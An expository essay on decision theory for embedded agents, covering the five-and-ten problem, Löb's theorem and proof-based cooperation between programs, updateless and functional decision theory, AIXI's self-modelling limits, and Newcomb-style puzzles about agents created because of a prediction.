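*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes problems that EDT and CDT face when the agent is part of the world it models. EDT needs the probability of an outcome given an act, which is the probability of both occurring divided by the probability of the act. If the agent is certain that it won't do the act, both probabilities are zero and the result is undefined. CDT sets the act from outside, so it needs a model that represents the act as a single variable. A detailed model of a computer represents transistors rather than acts, and a simplified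 model may leave out something important, such as the chance that the agent will overheat if it chooses an act that takes a lot of computation.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent might avoid probabilities altogether and look for proofs about what each act would bring. The five-and-ten problem shows how this can go wrong even in a trivial choice. A $5 note and a $10 note lie on a table, and the agent may take one of them. Let A be the amount it takes and U the amount it ends up with, so that U = A. The agent knows this, and it also knows its own program, which follows this rule:

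- Search for a proof that, for some x greater than y, (A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y).
- If the search succeeds, take $5. Otherwise, take $10.

The arrow is the "if … then" of formal logic. A statement of this form is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. It is therefore true whenever its first part is false, and logicians then call it vacuously true.

The agent takes the $5 even under this sensible-looking rule, which requires a proof that the $5 is worth more. It finds a proof that taking $5 yields $5 and taking $10 yields nothing. Both claims are true, the first because the agent does take the $5 and gets $5, and the second vacuously, because it never takes the $10.

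It may seem that no such proof could exist before the agent had chosen. Löb's theorem explains why one does. Let T be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let □P stand for "T proves P". The theorem is:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

In words, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. An essay in the review Inference traces the theorem to a question from the logician Leon Henkin, who asked whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable. Löb's theorem implies that it is. The essay calls the theorem surprising because, if the axioms are sound, □P → P is true for every P, yet the system can prove □P → P only when it can prove P.

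The post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* gives the agent's proof in symbols, and *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* explains it line by line. Let S be the sentence "(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0)".

1. A = 5 → U = 5. The agent gets whatever it takes.
2. A = 5 → (A = 10 → U = 0). If it takes the $5, it doesn't take the $10, and anything said about taking the $10 is vacuously true.
3. □S → A = 5. If S is provable, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.
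4. □S → S. This follows from the first three lines.
5. S. This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem.
6. A = 5. The agent finds the proof of S and acts on it.

The first post expresses uncertainty about whether the argument is valid. It is valid for the rule above if the search is long enough, because an agent following that rule takes the $5 whenever it finds a proof of this kind. Line 3 could fail for an agent that looked for other proofs first.

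The coffee example in *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* makes the fault in the rule easier to see. An agent can drink coffee, worth 1 to it, or kill itself, worth −100. Its rule is to kill itself if it can prove that it will, and otherwise to drink the coffee. A proof that it will kill itself would make it do so. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists, and the agent kills itself. The agent with the banknotes follows much the same rule. Taking the $10 would pay $10, so "A = 10 → U = 0" can be true only if the agent takes the $5. Proving that statement therefore amounts to proving that the agent will take the $5. A contributor to the discussion *pitfalls with proofs* likewise says that an agent is vulnerable if it would do something because it had a proof that it was going to.

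One repair is to require the agent to take an act immediately whenever it proves that it won't. If its proof system is sound, it can then never prove that it won't take the $10, so it can't prove that the $10 is worthless either. But the rule also commits the agent to doing something terrible if it ever proves that it won't, and only the soundness of the system prevents such a proof. If the agent's search has a limited length, the rule excludes only the proofs that are short enough to find.

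Another repair is to make the agent slightly unpredictable, so that every act has some chance of happening. Soares and Fallenstein object that the agent may then misjudge the acts it rarely takes. They imagine an agent that chooses well only on the rare occasions when cosmic rays hit its circuits. If it has chosen well, it has probably been damaged and would pay a lot to be reset. An agent that uses EDT may count the damage against the better act, although choosing well would not have caused it.

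### Programs that prove each other's cooperation

The same kind of circular proof can also help agents. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study programs that read each other's code before playing a prisoner's dilemma. In their version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1.

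A program can secure cooperation by checking whether its opponent's code is identical to its own, but it will then defect if the two differ by even a single character. DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", doesn't require identical code. It searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

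Two DupocBots cooperate with each other whenever k is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This is surprising because one might expect an endless regress, in which each has to prove that the other proves that the first proves something, and so on until they run out of space and both defect.

This follows from a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources, which is the subject of *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016). Let □ₖP stand for "P has a proof of at most k symbols", and let P(k) be a statement about the number k. If the system can prove □ₖP(k) → P(k) for all k above some number, then P(k) has a proof of at most k symbols for every k above some, possibly larger, number.

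Now let P(k) be "DupocBot cooperates with its copy when both search up to k symbols". If P(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, DupocBot finds it and cooperates, which makes P(k) true. This argument can be formalized in the system, so the system proves □ₖP(k) → P(k). By the theorem, such a proof of P(k) exists for every large enough k, so both programs find it and cooperate.

Nobody can exploit DupocBot, because it cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and its proof system proves only true statements. A player who faces DupocBot therefore can't gain by replacing their own DupocBot with another program. DupocBot will defect against any program that defects, so that program will earn 0 instead of 2. A programmer follows the same rule if she starts an agent only after proving from its code that it will pay her.

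The circular proof can lead programs to cooperate or to defect, depending on how they use it. Two CupodBots, short for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection", defect against each other if k is large enough, even though their rule sounds more generous than DupocBot's. Duclaux and colleagues prove results like this by swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a program and the proofs it searches for. Each proof becomes another proof of the same length, so the swapped programs do the opposite of what the originals did. Swapping the words in DupocBot gives CupodBot, so two CupodBots defect because two DupocBots cooperate. The same method solves the open problem of what happens when a DupocBot meets a CupodBot. The swap shows that they must act differently, and DupocBot can't be the one that cooperates while the other defects, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

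Löb's theorem does not help when a statement is true only because some search fails. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with everyone except CupodBot. It searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, fails to find one when it faces DupocBot, and so cooperates. To cooperate in return, DupocBot needs a proof of at most k symbols that the program's search through all proofs of up to k symbols will fail. Nobody knows whether such a short proof exists. If it does, a system can prove in about n symbols that none of its own proofs of up to about n symbols leads to a contradiction. Whether any system can do that is an open question.

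The paper also examines which programs survive when those that earn more become more common. With a library of eight programs, every simulated population ended in full cooperation. That share falls to 95.9% if the open cases turn out the other way. These results assume that the programs can read each other's code. The paper proves that if both players can change what their programs do without the other noticing, the equilibrium outcomes are those of the ordinary game, so both defect.

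### When the agent can simulate its predictor

More computing power can leave an agent worse off. Suppose that Newcomb's predictor has only modest computing resources. She looks for a short proof that the agent will take one box, and she fills box B only if she finds one. The agent knows her method and has enough computing power to simulate her completely. It works out what she put in B and then takes both boxes, because the second box adds $1,000.

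The predictor can't simulate the agent, but she can work out in a few lines of reasoning that an agent that first calculates her prediction and then picks the better option will take both boxes. She therefore leaves B empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A simpler agent that took one box because it couldn't simulate her would have got the million.

Decision theorists call this problem "agent simulates predictor". In the formal version from *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor*, the agent proves that taking one box would yield $0 but does not prove that it would yield $1,000,000. A contributor accepts that taking both boxes may be right in this version, because the agent's system does not prove that the predictor's system is consistent, but still worries that the agent proves only the unfavourable statement. Both statements are vacuously true because the agent never takes one box,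 so one would expect it to prove both or neither.

Updateless choice does not obviously solve the problem. An updateless agent sets aside what it has observed, but this agent worked out the box's contents from facts it knew from the start, without looking inside. To act as the simpler agent does, it would also have to set aside some of its own calculations, and would need a way to decide which ones.

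Soares and Fallenstein describe a game by Vladimir Slepnev in which the better predictor wins less money. A human and an agent that can simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human doesn't understand the agent in detail but knows that it predicts well, and so writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, its best reply. An agent's makers may often be in the human's position, since a programmer can start an agent that reasons far better than she does.

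### Two attempts to suppose the impossible

All these cases depend on what an agent should suppose when it considers an act that it won't do. Under FDT, it should suppose that its own procedure gives a different output. If that procedure is a fixed program, this is a counterpossible, a supposition of something impossible. Soares and Fallenstein describe two attempts to make such suppositions precise. Both use updateless decision theory (UDT), a forerunner of FDT that the computer scientist Wei Dai proposed in 2009.

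One attempt uses a diagram like those of causal decision theory, but with an extra node for the output of the agent's algorithm. Arrows run from this node to everything that depends on the output, including the acts of copies and the forecasts of good predictors. The agent sets the node to each policy in turn, follows the arrows and compares the results. This works well once someone has drawn the diagram, but nobody has a general method for drawing it. The agent would have to recognise its own algorithm in another machine, even if someone had rewritten it in another programming language or deliberately disguised it. It would also have to know how strongly to connect its output to an opponent that copies it 80% of the time, or to a predictor whose model of it is only roughly right.

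The other attempt uses proofs instead of a diagram. The agent has a description of its program and of the whole world, including any copies and predictors. It ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome in that order, it checks each of its policies for a proof in ordinary arithmetic that the policy would lead to the outcome. It adopts the first policy for which it finds such a proof. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor who runs the agent's code, it finds no proof that either policy leads to $1,001,000. It then finds a proof that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000, and takes one box. The agent doesn't need to be told that the predictor is running a copy of it, because the proof already accounts for this.

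This procedure also solves the five-and-ten problem. The agent begins with the best outcome, $10, and asks whether taking the $5 would lead to it. Because taking the $5 pays $5, this could be proved only if it could also be proved that the agent won't take the $5. But if the agent found such a proof, it would take the $5, and a false statement would have been proved in arithmetic. The agent therefore finds no such proof and goes on to prove, correctly, that taking the $10 pays $10. Soares and Fallenstein credit Tsvi Benson-Tilsen with the general result that an agent reasoning this way about itself picks the best policy for which it can prove an outcome.

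No computer could carry out this method in full, because no program can always tell whether a proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein accept this, since they want to define the best policy, not write a practical program. A greater difficulty is that the agent must prove what a policy leads to, which it often can't do if the world involves chance or if other agents are themselves searching for proofs about what it will do.

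The method also fails when someone applies it to a program other than the one doing the reasoning. Suppose a program always outputs "Low", which has a payoff of 1, while "Medium" would have a payoff of 2 and "High" a payoff of 3. An observer looking for the program's best policy can prove that it doesn't output "Medium". The observer can therefore also prove the vacuously true statement "if it outputs Medium, the payoff is 3", and may conclude that "Medium" is best. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether it makes sense to say what would happen if such a program chose otherwise, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

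### Schwarz's objection and the replies to it

The problem with the observer's reasoning is an instance of a more general one. Schwarz points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* that mathematicians often suppose impossible things in order to refute them. For example, they suppose that there is a largest prime number, derive a contradiction and conclude that there isn't one. They accept whatever follows from the supposition, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT in fact recommends one box, then supposing that it recommends two implies that B would be empty, but also that B would hold a million and that B would contain a round square. The agent can't compare its options if each impossible one leads to every outcome.

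Schwarz also doubts that an agent can assign sensible probabilities under such a supposition. The agent would presumably remain certain of the axioms of arithmetic, which imply that the supposition is false. It would then be certain of the axioms but not of what follows from them, which violates the ordinary rules of probability. Schwarz also considers a procedure that actually gives different answers to two problems, and asks whether an agent that imagines a different answer to the first may keep the answer to the second fixed. If it may not, FDT could recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

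The best reply draws on Benson-Tilsen's result. An agent can derive everything from a supposition only if it can prove that the supposition is false, and an agent that chooses by searching for proofs can't prove this about any of its own options while it is choosing. This difference between truth and provability is what lets the agent take the $10 in the five-and-ten problem, although Schwarz says that the difference won't help. The difference doesn't help an observer who can work out what the program does, so the reply explains how an agent can deliberate but not what would really have happened if the agent had chosen otherwise.

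A defender of FDT can answer the point about probability in a similar way. Soares and Fallenstein note that someone can know the laws of logic and a program's code without knowing what the program outputs. Every reasoner with limited time is certain of some claims and uncertain of their consequences, so FDT is not alone in violating the ordinary rules of probability. If the agent is uncertain of its own output, it can give each possible output some probability and condition on each in turn. But Soares and Fallenstein warn that conditioning on what a program outputs may bring back the problems of EDT, in which an unlikely act is evidence of whatever would have produced it.

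Schwarz suggests a simpler supposition, in which the agent asks what would be the case if it were the kind of agent who chooses a given act. This is possible, since agents of either kind could exist. The supposition works in the case of the programmer who examines an agent before she starts it, because if the agent had been the kind that refuses to pay, she would not have started it. It is less clear what the supposition implies for a twin in another room. If only one of the twins were a different kind of agent, the other would act as before, so the theory would still need a rule for when a change in one agent extends to another.

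None of these replies answers Schwarz's question about what to keep fixed. Soares and Fallenstein put the same question another way. They ask which laws of logic an algorithm would break if it gave a different output, and what would then happen to other algorithms. They concede that the question may be meaningless and that there may be no satisfactory way to answer it.

### Universal agents that include themselves

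AIXI, the ideal learner that cannot represent its own double, faces a similar problem. It considers every environment whose probabilities some program can approximate from below, and gives more weight to simpler ones. Its own choices are harder to compute than anything in these environments, so none of them contains an AIXI. Vanessa Kosoy argued more generally on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an agent is too big to fit into its own hypothesis space, because it has to work with all its hypotheses at once and is therefore more complex than any of them. She compared this to the paradoxes of self-reference in logic. Her proposed remedy, infra-Bayesianism, is a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses don't include the truth. She claimed it basically solves Newcomb's problem and others like it.

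A more obvious remedy is to let AIXI treat its own actions as part of the world and predict them as it predicts everything else. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* proves that this can fail even in a very simple environment, where the agent outputs a 0 or a 1 and then observes the same digit. For some infinite sequences of actions, the modified agent never becomes reliably certain that the next observation will match its action. The probability it gives to the whole sequence of observations falls towards zero, whereas the original AIXI keeps that probability above a fixed positive number. The modified agent fails because it treats each action as evidence for or against its hypotheses, so a misleading sequence of actions can repeatedly shift weight away from the correct one.

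The result is limited, because no program could generate the troublesome sequences and the agent might never choose one. The agent's probabilities can add up to less than one, because some of the programs it considers stop producing output. Rescaling them to add up to one partly fixes the problem, because the agent then learns to predict any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. It is not yet known whether this also works in environments that involve chance.

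Agents that model each other face a further difficulty, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains with two players. Each has a list of policies that the other might follow and works out its own best policy. That policy may not be on the other player's list. Adding it can change the other player's best policy, which may then be missing from the first player's list, and so on. The players need lists that already include the best policies for agents who use those lists.

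Earlier researchers met this need with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably output, including programs that consult the oracle. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adds another device, which answers questions about the agent's own predictions. These predictions cover worlds in which other agents rely on the same predictions, and the paper proves that a consistent set of answers exists. Unlike the reflective oracle, the new device requires all agents to start with the same beliefs, and they can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Agents using either device need unlimited computing power.

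These agents have beliefs about whole worlds that include them, whereas AIXI has beliefs only about its environment. They predict their own actions along with everything else, so they can learn about other agents from what they do. Such an agent cooperates with its exact copy in a prisoner's dilemma, as an EDT agent would.

The paper argues that agents are often similar because they share an origin, as with AI systems built on the same base model or organisms that share genes. An embedded agent that prefers simple hypotheses expects some similarity from the start, because a world with two similar agents takes less information to describe than a world with two unrelated ones.

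The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, such agents settle into a pattern in which each does what is best according to its own beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts them. But an agent's beliefs about acts it never takes may still be wrong. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that wrongly believed the $10 note to be worthless would never take it and never find out. Researchers who study AIXI have responded by making agents explore, and the paper suggests adapting their methods to embedded agents. Exploration would reveal what the $10 note is worth, but not whether an agent that refused to pay its maker would have existed, because no agent can observe a world in which its maker never started it.

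## Does an agent created because of a prediction have reason to fulfil it?

An agent can work out how likely its maker was to create it, given how it chooses, even though it cannot observe a world in which it was never created. In *You're in Newcomb's Box* (2011), the pseudonymous writer HonoreDB asks whether this likelihood should affect the agent's choice.

In the post, a trustworthy being called Omega shows you two boxes, A and B, each holding $100. You may take both or only B, and your choice will have no other consequences. Omega then tells you that a god called Prometheus created you. Prometheus had many blueprints for human embryos, and he predicted how the person grown from each one would choose in this situation. If he expected the person to take only B, he created the embryo and implanted it in a woman. Otherwise, he filed the blueprint away. His predictions were very good but not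 perfect.

Newcomb's predictor decides what to put in box B, whereas Prometheus doesn't change the money but decides whether to create the agent who chooses. HonoreDB suggests thinking of yourself as part of the contents of box B, present only if you leave box A behind.

### What existing is worth

The case for taking one box depends on how much the agent values existing. Let V be that value in dollars, leaving out the money in the boxes and counting never having existed as zero. Let p be the chance that Prometheus judges a blueprint correctly, the same for both kinds of person. An agent that doesn't take its existence for granted compares two policies:

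- take only B: p × (V + 100)
- take both: (1 − p) × (V + 200)

Prometheus creates an agent only if he judges that it has the one-box policy, so an agent with the two-box policy exists only if he made a mistake.

| V | p | Take only B | Take both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.99 | $1,089 | $12 |
| $1,000 | 0.5 | $550 | $600 |
| $0 | 0.99 | $99 | $2 |
| $0 | 0.6 | $60 | $80 |
| −$1,000 | 0.99 | −$891 | −$8 |

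For any V above −$150, taking one box is the better policy when

p > (V + 200) / (2V + 300).

If V is $1,000, Prometheus needs to be right just over 52% of the time. If V is zero, he needs to be right more than two-thirds of the time. The more the agent values existing, the closer the threshold comes to one half, without ever reaching it. An agent that thinks its maker's guesses are no better than a coin toss should therefore always take both boxes. A commenter on *Newcomb's Grandfather*, a related puzzle in which the predictor kills the grandfather of anyone she expects to take both boxes, observes that someone with no idea how accurate the predictor is might reasonably treat her guesses as coin tosses.

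The agent in the last row of the table would rather never have existed, so its better policy is to take both boxes, which makes its creation unlikely. HonoreDB accepts that some people would hate to die but wouldn't mind never having lived, and for them V may be close to zero. He gives his own existence a positive value because he thinks the universe is better with him in it. This differs from thinking he would have lost something by not being born, though either view can be used to set V.

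### Taking existence as known

When Omega speaks, the agent already knows that Prometheus created it, so it will have V + 100 if it takes only B and V + 200 if it takes both boxes. V is the same in both cases and p no longer matters, so the choice is between $100 and $200. CDT and EDT agents therefore take both boxes, as they do in transparent Newcomb. Doing so would be evidence that Prometheus misjudged the agent's blueprint, but an EDT agent has no reason to mind that.

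If Prometheus never makes mistakes, every agent he creates takes one box. For an EDT agent that is certain of this, the value of taking both boxes is undefined. One reader of the post says he would take both boxes even if an omniscient maker had created him to take one, and that if this contradicts the story, the story was already paradoxical.

Many readers replied that anyone making the decision already exists, so it makes no sense for them to reason as if they might not. Other readers answered that the same reasoning would lead you to take both boxes in transparent Newcomb, where you can already see the million.

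This answer does not challenge causal and evidential theorists, who accept that result. It is a problem only for someone who would leave the $1,000 in transparent Newcomb but take both boxes from Prometheus, because that person has to find a difference between the two cases.

One suggestion is that Prometheus examined embryos, which can't think, and that by the time a person can consider the problem, they have already been selected. But another reader asks whether it would matter if the predictor in transparent Newcomb had filled the box before you were born. It is hard to see why it would. If the predictor correctly worked out how you would reason as an adult, her forecast depends on that reasoning in the same way whenever she made it.

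Another suggestion concerns what the agent must be willing to do. In a strict version of transparent Newcomb, the predictor fills B only if she expects the agent to leave A behind whether it sees that B is full or empty. Aris Katsaris, the most persistent critic of one-boxing in the discussion, compares being willing to take only an empty box to brain damage. Whatever its merits, this complaint doesn't apply to Prometheus. Nobody he rejects ever faces the boxes, so his agents never have to choose after an unfavourable prediction.

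This points to a better candidate for the difference, which is that the people Prometheus rejects don't exist to bear any loss. Katsaris argues that you can't reward or punish people who don't exist, so they have nothing to win or lose in such a bet. A reader who accepts updateless choice tries to build this into the theory by adding up the results for every version of himself, in any possible world, that faces the decision. The versions Prometheus never created don't face it, and each of the others gets $200 by taking both boxes and $100 by taking one.

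The same reader then rightly doubts his own sum, because it leaves out how the policy affects the number of versions of you. Suppose Prometheus considers your blueprint in a hundred possible worlds and is right in 99 of them. If your policy is to take one box, 99 versions of you get $100 each, for a total of $9,900. If your policy is to take both, one version gets $200. Taking both boxes gives a higher average for the people who exist, and taking one gives a higher total. Another reader makes the same point by saying that a total utilitarian would take one box and an average utilitarian would take both. The calculation with V uses totals, since a world without the agent counts as zero instead of being left out. An agent that refuses to count such worlds as zero can consistently leave the $1,000 behind in transparent Newcomb and still take both boxes from Prometheus.

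### Whether existence is evidence

One defender of the one-box policy argues that an agent shouldn't update on its own existence. An agent's confidence in a claim before an observation should equal the probability-weighted average of its confidence after each possible result. If finding that it exists makes the agent more confident that Prometheus expected one box, some other result should make it less confident. But the only other result is that the agent doesn't exist, which it could never observe, so the updates can't balance.

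Another reader replies that the agent learns from Omega's report. Omega might have said that Prometheus preferred people who take both boxes, so the agent could have observed a different result. A more general reply is that people often learn from their own survival. A patient who wakes after a dangerous operation has some reason to think that the surgeon was good, even though a patient who died could not have observed that result.

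The agent is therefore entitled to believe that it exists and that Prometheus expected it to take one box. It can choose updatelessly without doubting either belief, as long as it sets both aside when it picks a policy. A critic can fairly ask why an agent should care about possibilities that it knows did not happen. That question is about what the agent values and how it should choose, so it would remain even if everyone agreed about what the agent should believe.

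### A higher price

Leaving $100 behind is a small sacrifice, so readers may accept the one-box policy without noticing that it could require much larger ones. In the discussion of *You're in Newcomb's Box*, Katsaris describes a version in which Prometheus creates only people he expects to choose horrible self-mutilation over a million dollars.

Katsaris would take the money. He accepts that if Prometheus is right 99.99% of the time, for each person like him there will be about ten thousand who mutilate themselves. But he already knows which kind of person he is, and he is concerned about himself rather than the others.

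He is right that what most people in his position do gives him no reason to do the same. But an updateless agent doesn't argue from what most people do. It compares the two policies. Let V be the value of an unharmed life, as before, and let W be the value of the life that is left after the mutilation:

- choose the mutilation: 0.9999 × W
- choose the money: 0.0001 × (V + 1,000,000)

If V is $10 million, the policy of choosing the money is worth $1,100. The agent would therefore accept any injury that left its life worth more than $1,100, even if it lost almost everything it values about being alive. It would refuse only if the life Prometheus offers is worth almost nothing or is worse than not existing. Prometheus can demand this much because the agent compares his demand with never having existed.

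A defender of updateless choice can accept this result by arguing that a hard life is still better than none. One who rejects it has to say that never existing isn't a loss an agent can weigh against an injury. But that also removes the reason for leaving $100 behind in the original case, unless Prometheus's choice of people matters for some other reason. HonoreDB didn't want readers to accept such demands either. He asked them to refute his argument, which goes on to treat evolution as a maker like Prometheus.

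### Bob the Jerk

Prometheus created the agent from whom he wants something, but in the puzzle of Bob the Jerk, the person who benefits did not create the agent. Omega gives you a machine that can create Bob, whose company would make every day of your life worse. In another possible world, Bob exists and you don't, and he has a machine that can create you. He uses it if and only if he predicts that you would create him if your positions were reversed.

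Let Y be the value of a day of your life without Bob, and let X be the amount his presence takes away from it. Suppose the world that starts with you and the world that starts with Bob are equally likely. If your policy is to refuse to create him, you get Y in one world and nothing in the other, an average of Y/2. If your policy is to create him, you exist in both worlds and get Y − X in each. Creating him is better as long as X is less than half of Y. If a day without Bob is worth $100 to you, you should create him if his presence lowers that value by $30, because $70 is more than $50, but not if it lowers it by $60.

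The two worlds may not be equally likely. The only Bobs that matter are those who would create specifically you, so a full description of such a Bob has to include you. If simpler possibilities are more probable, Bob is less probable than you are. Suppose that a thousand worlds start with you for every one that starts with him. Refusing to create him gives you 1,000 × Y, and creating him gives you 1,001 × (Y − X), so you should create him only if he spoils less than about 0.1% of your day. You can also imagine an Anti-Bob, who creates you only if you refuse to create Bob. On the other hand, if you reason about one particular Bob in complete detail, a full description of you has to include him too, and the difference in complexity may disappear.

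A coin toss avoids these difficulties. Suppose Prometheus draws up one blueprint for you and one for Bob, then tosses a fair coin. It lands heads, so he creates you and lets you decide whether to create Bob. If it had landed tails, he would have created Bob and let him decide whether to create you. The coin toss also allows a simpler version without Bob. Prometheus tells you that he created you because the coin landed heads, but that on tails he would have created you only if he expected you to pay him $100 on heads. He now asks for the $100.

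If he predicts perfectly, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (V − 100) + 0.5 × V = V − 50, and the policy of refusing is worth V/2. An updateless agent therefore pays whenever it values its existence at more than $100, while an agent that takes its existence and the result of the toss as known keeps the money.

This is nearly the same as the problem in *Counterfactual Mugging*, where Omega tosses a fair coin and asks you for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. The policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, although by the time Omega asks, you know you will get nothing in return. You exist whichever way the coin lands, so nobody can object that there is no one to win the $10,000. Someone who pays Omega but refuses Prometheus must therefore think that never existing is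 not a loss in the way that missing out on $10,000 is.

The coin toss also changes what kind of reason the agent could have. In the original case, Prometheus created the agent because he expected it to take one box. Here he created it because the coin landed heads, and he would have done so whatever he expected. Yet the updateless argument for paying is as strong as before, because it depends on what would have happened to the agent in other circumstances and not on the agent's actual history.

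### The agent may be the simulation

A causal theorist can also argue for taking one box by questioning whether the agent knows that Prometheus has created it. This argument does not require setting aside anything the agent knows.

Suppose Prometheus makes his predictions by simulating the person who would grow from a blueprint, down to their thoughts, and showing them two simulated boxes. The simulated person hears the same speech from Omega and thinks, "I already exist." In a sense this is true, but Prometheus has not yet decided whether to create anyone from the blueprint. If the simulated person takes both boxes, he files the blueprint away and does not create the person. The simulated person's choice comes before his decision and causes it in the ordinary way. The real person and the simulated one have the same experiences, so neither can tell which they are. Katsaris, who rejects every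 other argument for taking one box from Prometheus, concedes that he can see the use of doing what Prometheus wants in this version, at least for people who care about being created in the real world.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, examine how far this kind of argument can go. In Newcomb's problem, they consider a CDT agent that thinks it equally likely that it is the real chooser and that it is the predictor's simulation. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in B. If it is real, taking one box costs it $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better by

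0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

A credence of just over 0.1% in being the simulation would be enough to make one-boxing better.

Prometheus has less to offer than a million dollars, so the agent needs a higher credence. Let q be its credence that it is the simulation, and suppose that it expects its real counterpart to take one box. In the simulation, taking one box gains V + 100, because Prometheus then creates a person who lives and collects $100. In reality, taking one box loses $100. It is better when

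q × (V + 100) > (1 − q) × 100.

If V is $1,000, q has to be above about 8.3%. An agent that expects to take both boxes has an even stronger reason to change its mind. If Prometheus's simulations are perfect, he never creates such an agent, so it should conclude that it is a simulation, which would give it a causal reason to take one box.

Cooper and colleagues' agent reaches the same result as an FDT agent, but by different reasoning. An FDT agent supposes that its decision settles both its own act and the forecast, whereas Cooper and colleagues' agent supposes that it is settling only one of them and doesn't know which.

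The argument also assumes that the simulated person cares about the real one. A simulated person who cares only about their own future gains nothing by causing someone else's creation if Prometheus will switch them off whatever they choose. Katsaris says he wouldn't mind if someone turned off his simulation. Cooper and colleagues avoid the problem by assigning utility to the outcome of the whole episode, so that every copy of the agent wants the same outcome. That is reasonable if the agent's aim is for a person with its blueprint to live and prosper, but less so if the agent is strictly selfish.

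### How much credence to give it

If the predictor is imperfect, as most are, it is more complicated for the agent to work out whether it is in a simulation or in reality. Cooper and colleagues take a predictor who is right 75% of the time and model her as flipping a fair coin. On heads, she fills B or leaves it empty at random. On tails, she simulates the agent and does what the simulation indicates. The agent therefore chooses once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, once as a simulation and once in reality.

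Philosophers disagree about such cases, which have the same structure as the Sleeping Beauty problem. "Halfers" argue that the agent was going to face the boxes at least once however the coin landed, so facing them is no evidence about the coin. On their view, the agent should give tails a probability of one half and split that equally between its two places on tails, which makes the probability that it is the simulation one quarter. "Thirders" divide their credence in proportion to how often each place is expected to occur, which gives one third to each of the three places. With the usual prizes, a CDT agent with either credence takes one box.

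Cooper and colleagues use a generalised form of the thirders' rule to ask whether this works for all Newcomb-like problems. They compare a CDT agent's choices with the *ex ante* optimal policy, the one that looks best before the problem begins. They evaluate policies by conditioning on them, as an updateless EDT agent would. The agent may randomise. A policy is acceptable to CDT if an agent who expects to follow it sees no causal advantage in doing anything else.

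They prove that the *ex ante* optimal policy is acceptable to CDT whenever the rest of the world responds to the agent as if it ran a fixed number of simulations of the agent and acted on the results. For smoother dependence that no fixed number of simulations could reproduce, they get the same result by modelling only how the world would respond to small changes in the agent's policy. They also give a version of the rule without simulations, in which the more strongly a part of the world responds to the agent's policy, the more credence the agent gives to being that part.

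However, other policies may also be acceptable under CDT, including very bad ones. In one of the paper's examples, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora. Theodora chooses twice, with a drug wiping her memory in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Each time, she behaves as if she had simulated Dorothea three times and, with probability 5/6, done what most of the simulations did. There are six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea assigns probability 6/7 to being simulated.

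Dorothea does best by cooperating with a probability of about 0.88, and CDT accepts this policy. But it also accepts two other policies, always defecting and cooperating with a probability of about 0.36, the second of which is the worst policy of all. If she expects to follow the worst policy, she sees no advantage in choosing differently just once, because each choice applies in only one of the seven places she might be. So having the right beliefs about where she might be allows her to choose well but doesn't ensure that she will.

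The kind of predictor also matters. Cooper and colleagues prove that when a small change in the agent's policy can cause a sudden jump in how the world responds, there are problems in which no reasonable set of beliefs about where the agent is makes the best policy acceptable under CDT. Beliefs are reasonable, roughly, if the agent gives some credence to being each exact copy of itself that might exist, and none to being in a situation that never occurs. A maker might respond this abruptly by creating agents that are certain to take one box but rejecting any with even a tiny chance of taking both. The guarantee would then no longer cover his agents, though the theorem doesn't establish that they would be among the problem cases.

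The results also require different runs of the agent to randomise independently. Prometheus could break this condition by giving the simulation and the real person the same random numbers. Agents that can't randomise at all are also a problem, because the paper's version of CDT works badly for them even in much simpler cases. A deterministic program that knows it is deterministic may be such an agent.

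### Predicting without simulating

Prometheus may not need to simulate anyone. He has a blueprint for an embryo, and he might check it for a gene that most one-boxers carry. In that case no simulated person faces the boxes, so someone looking at them has no ordinary reason to suspect that they are a simulation themselves.

Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that the method of prediction matters to a causal theorist. If the predictor relies on the agent's DNA, a CDT agent that could bind itself to an act at any time after its birth would still take both boxes. It would take one box only if it chose from a standpoint before its birth, from which it could imagine altering its genes. Cooper and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their theorems by evaluating policies evidentially and leaving open how the dependence arises.

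Their general rule could therefore lead a CDT agent to take one box even when Prometheus had only tested for a gene. But the agent would have to give some credence to being the test or the gene, because its behaviour was correlated with them. If it reasoned the same way about the smoking lesion, it would refrain from smoking whenever its policy was evidence that it had the lesion. Most causal theorists would regard that as giving up their theory, so the simulation argument is much more convincing when the prediction actually involves a simulation.

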